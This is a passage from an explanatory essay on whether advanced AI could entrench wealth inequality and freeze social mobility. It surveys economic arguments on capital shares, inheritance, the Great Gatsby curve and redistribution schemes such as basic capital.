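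Laine's essay gives a more cautious version of the calculation. If American billionaires gave 1 per cent of their wealth to the rest of the world, their wealth would have to double 16 times before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. If they gave 10 per cent, as Amodei has promised to do, about 13 doublings would be enough. Those 13 doublings would take roughly 300 years at 3 per cent annual growth, or 13 years if their wealth doubled every year. So the argument from generosity works within a lifetime only if AI makes growth explosive, as both writers think it might.

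It also needs the very rich to remain generous towards strangers. One sceptical reader replied that such altruism depends on culture, which superintelligence would probably change in ways nobody can foresee. A law guaranteeing everyone a share would be safer than a pledge, but passing one would depend on politics.

Alexander and Laine hardly disagree about comfort, since the essay says that sufficiently strong AI need not leave anybody poor. They differ over what else is worth worrying about. If everyone received a moon and the Amodei family kept its galaxies, absolute mobility would be close to 100 per cent and relative mobility could be zero. Alexander replies that people who could own a moon should not spend the most important years in history trying to own a bigger one. That is sensible advice about how to live, but it does not address whether families that owned galaxies would also make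 all the decisions.

### How the argument became a slogan

By 2025 a short version of the argument was circulating in San Francisco as a joke that you have a few years to escape the permanent underclass. Alexander traces the joke to several articles, including Laine's and one on inherited capital by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and refers newcomers to an explainer in the New Yorker. The phrase reached many more people on 30 April 2026, when the New York Times published Sun's essay *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night*.

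Sun had interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists. In her newsletter post *notes on AI, labor, and China*, she quotes her opening claim that most people she knows in the AI industry think "the median person is screwed", but adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario. She described the permanent underclass to Truex as a meme and an exaggeration that most people in Silicon Valley don't sincerely believe in. In her experience, they do commonly expect AI to increase inequality and reduce mobility by default.

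The joke affects what people do. Sun often hears people in their twenties say they have to take a particular job to escape the underclass. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a podcast interview with Sun, AI researchers give the same fear as one of their motives for building the technology. Sun's evidence comes from conversations within one industry, so it shows that the idea is influential there but not how common it is elsewhere. When the essay spread on Instagram, one of the two most frequent responses was that America already had an underclass.

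The word "underclass" had an older meaning. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* quotes Isabel Sawhill's 1989 description of the underclass, which listed violent crime, drug abuse, teenage pregnancy and joblessness. The article rejects the prediction about AI. It argues that people's wants are unlimited, so workers displaced by machines will find other things to do, as they always have. It warns that a basic income paid for by AI would discourage work and create the underclass it was meant to prevent.

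The investor Marc Andreessen also dismissed the idea, and David George of his firm, a16z, argued that cheaper services create more demand and therefore more jobs, citing software and radiology among other examples. Sun answers that more demand for a service need not mean more demand for people to provide it. If AI learns new tasks faster than workers can retrain, output can grow while employment falls. Kantrowitz (2026), in *A Permanent AI-Driven Underclass?*, considers the prediction possible but unlikely, and far too pessimistic about human nature.

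These critics mostly dispute Laine's assumption. If people remain better than machines at enough valuable work, wages survive and the rest of the argument doesn't apply. The history of past technologies supports the critics, but in every case some work still required people. Sun, too, thought in spring 2026 that most jobs were much harder to automate than software. She worries more about the next few years, when displaced workers could suffer badly even if new jobs appear elsewhere. She also points out that wealthy customers' preference for human therapists or tutors won't help people who can't afford them.

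Other writers have applied the idea to countries instead of classes. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that countries that don't build frontier AI could become permanently irrelevant, even if the technology is safe and its makers prosper. Laine had expected something similar, because governments would struggle to extend a basic income to foreigners and would lose their main economic reason for admitting immigrants.

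The way people now become rich helps explain why well-paid programmers are anxious. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, count the Americans who are in the top tenth both for pay and for income from capital. They make up about 3 per cent of the population, a share that has risen steadily since the early 1980s, whereas in Mexico the figure is below 1 per cent. Americans who own a lot of capital now often earn high salaries too, and for someone without rich parents, a high salary is the obvious way to acquire capital. A programmer who expects salaries to disappear therefore has good reason to acquire it soon.

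## Models of inherited capital after full automation, from late 2025

Buying capital before salaries disappear keeps a family ahead only if capital earns most of the income afterwards and later savers cannot catch up. On 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that both would happen after full automation unless governments redistributed capital. They start from the economics of capital accumulation, whereas Laine's essay had reasoned mainly from talent and power.

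### The elasticity of substitution

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so each extra unit of capital earned less than the last, while better-equipped workers earned more. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop limiting inequality once robots can replace the workers.

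How strong the brake is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a number for how easily capital replaces labour. Trammell and Patel argue in words, but a standard formula, which treats σ as constant, shows how much it matters:

capital income / labour income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here a is the starting capital share, and K/L is capital per worker as a multiple of its starting level. Suppose the capital share starts at 40 per cent and capital per worker grows a hundredfold.

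| σ | Capital share afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.7% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | about 87% |

In the first case, the owners have a hundred times as many machines but less than a thirtieth of their old income. In the last case, they receive nearly everything.

Most evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. But those estimates come from economies in which machines could not do most jobs, so they are a poor guide to σ after AGI.

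American data show little sign of the change so far. Labour has long received about 60 per cent of national income. According to Trammell and Patel, its share has recently fallen as low as 56 per cent in American business outside farming, but it is higher and has changed less in the economy as a whole. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, said that employment among people of prime working age was at its highest since the peak of 2000. Imas saw no clear job losses from AI, apart from a possible slowdown in the hiring of junior software developers.

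### Who would own the machines?

Wealth is already much more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel give American Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. The highest national income Gini on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

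Trammell and Patel expect a figure higher than 0.75, because the rich own more of the assets that automation would make productive. The richest 1 per cent of Americans hold 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorest half hold 1 per cent. Most people cannot invest directly in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. The poorest half keep about half their wealth in property, usually a home, which Trammell and Patel think would gain little from automation. This last point is uncertain, as Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that housing may become more expensive relative to computers and robots.

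New companies now reshuffle wealth by making founders and early employees rich. Trammell and Patel, like Laine, expect this to stop "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Skill at investing would stop mattering too, because anyone with the same budget could buy the same AI advice.

In a fully automated economy, parents would no longer help their children much by passing on knowledge or talent. A child's eventual wealth would depend on how much the parents had per child and what fraction of it they left. Today, when heirs squander a fortune, they or their children can earn some of it back. After automation they could not, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital.

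Even so, inheritance would move some families up or down. A couple with $10 million and five children can leave each child $2 million, less than the only child of a couple with $3 million would get.

### Inequality and a frozen order

If every family has the same number of children, saves the same fraction of its income, earns the same return, pays the same tax rate and suffers no shocks, every fortune grows at the same pace and no family overtakes another. The IGE for wealth is then 1, whether the Gini is 0.95 or 0.2. Trammell and Patel show that inequality would stop growing under nearly the same conditions, so the case in which inequality is stable is also the one in which families never change rank.

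Families can change places in the wealth ranking if they save at different rates. Suppose two families both earn 10 per cent a year on their wealth, and one has a tenth of the other's wealth. The richer family spends half its income, so its fortune grows at 5 per cent a year. The poorer family spends 30 per cent, so its fortune grows at 7 per cent and overtakes the other in about 122 years. It would need about 244 years if it started with a hundredth of the other's wealth.

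Higher returns for the rich can prevent this. If the richer family earned 14 per cent, its wealth would also grow at 7 per cent and the poorer family would never catch up. Trammell and Patel think such a gap in returns will probably last, because good investments often have fixed costs or are open only to large investors. They concede that AI could narrow it by pooling small savings or making private companies easier to value.

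Explosive growth would make overtaking faster. If both families earned returns of 100 per cent a year, a rate Trammell and Patel use in one of their examples, and saved as before, the tenfold gap would close in about 18 years. The argument for a permanent order therefore depends heavily on unequal returns.

Trammell told Patel that people who never tire of accumulating wealth will save the most and eventually own most of it. They need not start out richest. But once the most persistent savers had reached the top, there would be little reason for the ranking to change further. A family with no capital could not start accumulating it without wages or gifts to save, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

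### What would happen to the Great Gatsby curve?

The relationship behind the Great Gatsby curve can disappear when inequality is extreme. *Income inequality and mobility in geometric Brownian motion with stochastic resetting* (Stojkoski, Jolakoski and colleagues, 2021) models each worker's income as growing by random steps until an event such as a layoff or retirement resets it to a starting level. When resets are frequent, few incomes become very large, and a person's present income only weakly predicts their income ten years later. Rarer resets make incomes more unequal and more persistent, which produces a Great Gatsby curve.

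Once the yearly reset rate falls below the average growth rate, the model enters what Stojkoski and colleagues call the "frozen regime". The Gini approaches 1 and cannot rise further, so it no longer varies with mobility. Their approximate formulas give these values when incomes grow by an average of 2 per cent a year:

| Incomes reset each year | Long-run Gini | Elasticity over ten years |
|---|---|---|
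| 12% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 6% | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Some people still change places in this regime, despite its name, which comes from physics. The model follows workers over ten years instead of comparing parents with children, so it shows only that the relationship can vanish. The model is relevant because Trammell and Patel expect wars, reckless heirs and other things that reset fortunes to become rarer.

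Solon's formula raises another problem: the IGE for earnings could fall while family background mattered more. Korinek expects AGI to make many valuable skills obsolete and to undermine the value of education. In Solon's model, that would lower p, the earnings return to human capital. Solon did not apply the formula to AGI, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If λ, the inheritance of endowments, stays at 0.2 and (1−γ)θp falls from 0.3 to 0.1, then

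β = (0.1 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.29

The IGE was 0.47 before the change, so earnings mobility rises.

But rich parents can still leave their children capital. Suppose one couple has ten times the earnings and ten times the capital of another, and both pass on all their capital. The richer couple's child inherits ten times as much capital as the other child, and can expect about three times the wages if the IGE is 0.47, or about twice if it is 0.29. If the IGE falls from 0.47 to 0.29 while capital rises from 40 to 87 per cent of the poorer child's income, the richer child's total income rises from about 5.8 to 9 times the poorer child's. A country could therefore move down the Great Gatsby chart, which shows earnings, while inheritance came to determine more of people's total income.

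### How much would work still pay?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share will approach 100 per cent. He argues that it could settle between 50 and 80 per cent. Investors buy machines only if the return covers the machines' loss of value and pays them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year and savers want 3 per cent, a machine must earn 33 per cent of its price every year. Fast progress makes machines better at replacing workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. Investors stop adding machines when the next one can't earn enough, and that may happen while wages are still a large part of income.

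Albrecht reports that Séb Krier, who writes about AI policy, reached a similar view, that a labour share of almost zero is a "knife-edge" case. In remarks quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Krier warns that such forecasts rely on many assumptions, any of which could change the result.

Albrecht is right that easy substitution alone does not take the capital share to 100 per cent. But the 33 per cent hurdle means a machine must earn back its price in about three years, which might be easy for robots that can build more robots. Shortages of land or energy could stop capital accumulation sooner. If the labour share settled at 20 or 30 per cent, people without capital could still save from their wages, although owners of existing fortunes would have far more to reinvest.

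In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what wages would be if computers could do every job. An employer would pay a person no more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Someone whose skills take ten times as much computing to copy could earn ten times as much, so schooling might still affect pay. But pay would stop keeping up with output. If machines had nine times the computing power needed to replace all human workers, wages would be at most 10 per cent of income, and at 99 times they would be at most 1 per cent.

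Yet total wages in Restrepo's model end up at least as high as before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines some workers moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they did before. Since they could earn their old wages there, workers as a group must earn at least that much in a competitive economy outside the zone. The proof fails if the zone has to compete with AI companies for scarce land or energy. Individual workers can also lose even when total wages rise. Korinek describes simulations in which wages collapse before automation is complete. If Restrepo is right, many children could earn more than their parents did while falling ever further behind people who inherit capital.

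People may also keep paying for human company. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into a "relational sector", where the person is part of what customers buy. Imas told Patel about an experiment in which people offered much more for a unique art print if a human had made it. Offers for the human-made print dropped sharply when there were 500 copies, but offers for the AI-made print did not change. Imas thinks nobody has the data to say how many jobs this preference could support.

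Replying to this line of argument in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Trammell (2026) agrees that the scarcity of human labour could in theory keep its share high. But Trammell expects scarcity only to slow the decline, because machines will keep supplying new things to buy. For example, original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 to under a fifth, although no other company can make it. People's time is also limited, so spending an evening with a human performer means giving up whatever the machines offer. If a few star entertainers earned most of the remaining wages, hardly anybody else could rise by working.

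### Would people still own the capital?

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises. But he rejects premises they leave unstated, especially that humans would keep most of the capital and that property rights would survive. He argues that if AI systems could own property, they would invest better than people and end up with nearly everything. If they could not, whoever held power might still ignore the owners' claims, as Borretti also argued. He adds that AI would probably end ageing, so the richest people might never leave an inheritance.

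Trammell and Patel say they are only exploring what follows from Piketty's model once capital drives growth. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means their conclusion depends on those assumptions. Mowshowitz's objections give people without capital no reason for optimism. He suggests that owners could also lose control, and that parents who never die could stay ahead of their children permanently.

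### Sharing the capital

Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier within a country as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings. But the rich might use their money to influence policy, and a robot army could protect a small elite from revolt.

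Taxing capital across borders would be harder. When a country raises its tax, investors can send their new investment elsewhere. Investors earning 5 per cent a year need around a decade to build up twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other, but at 100 per cent they need less than a year. Robot factories would not need local workers, so they could be built almost anywhere. A tax haven might outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax on capital with strong international coordination, though they are not confident that governments can achieve it.

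Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt workers during the transition. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax, a 50 per cent tax on capital income means that investments must earn 8 per cent before tax. Investors then build fewer machines, and the remaining workers produce and earn less. Governments can't solve this by coordinating, because savers can consume more instead of saving. The argument is strongest while wages still matter. It is weaker as an objection to reducing inequality, since a government can give the revenue to people without capital.

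The economist Tom Holden prefers a tax on consumption, which does not penalise saving. Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, could share income efficiently, though ownership would still become concentrated. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances and adding to small ones. About half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer, so an inheritance tax should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital do. It would also directly reduce the advantage children receive from their parents.

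Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of distributing the revenue by how much control they give citizens over capital:

| Scheme | What citizens get | Control over capital |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Votes for a government that taxes and regulates companies |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from capital the state owns | The state also votes as a shareholder |
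| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | They vote and collect dividends themselves |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Equipment of their own | They can physically shut it down |

They also mention universal basic services, such as free food and housing. The kill switch, an extreme illustration, is meant to replace workers' current power to strike. Imas prefers ownership to a basic income that the next government could cancel, but thinks it would be hard to choose which shares people should own, since today's leading AI company might fail.

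Equal grants of capital would leave families' wealth ranking unchanged at first, but they would make it easier to change later. If one family has 1 unit of capital and another has 100, a grant of 10 units to each reduces the ratio between them from 100 to 10. At the growth rates in the earlier example, the poorer family could then catch up in about 122 years instead of 244.

A national scheme would not help people in other countries. Poor countries have been able to catch up because imported machinery makes their plentiful workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up, leaving each country's income per person roughly proportional to the capital it started with.
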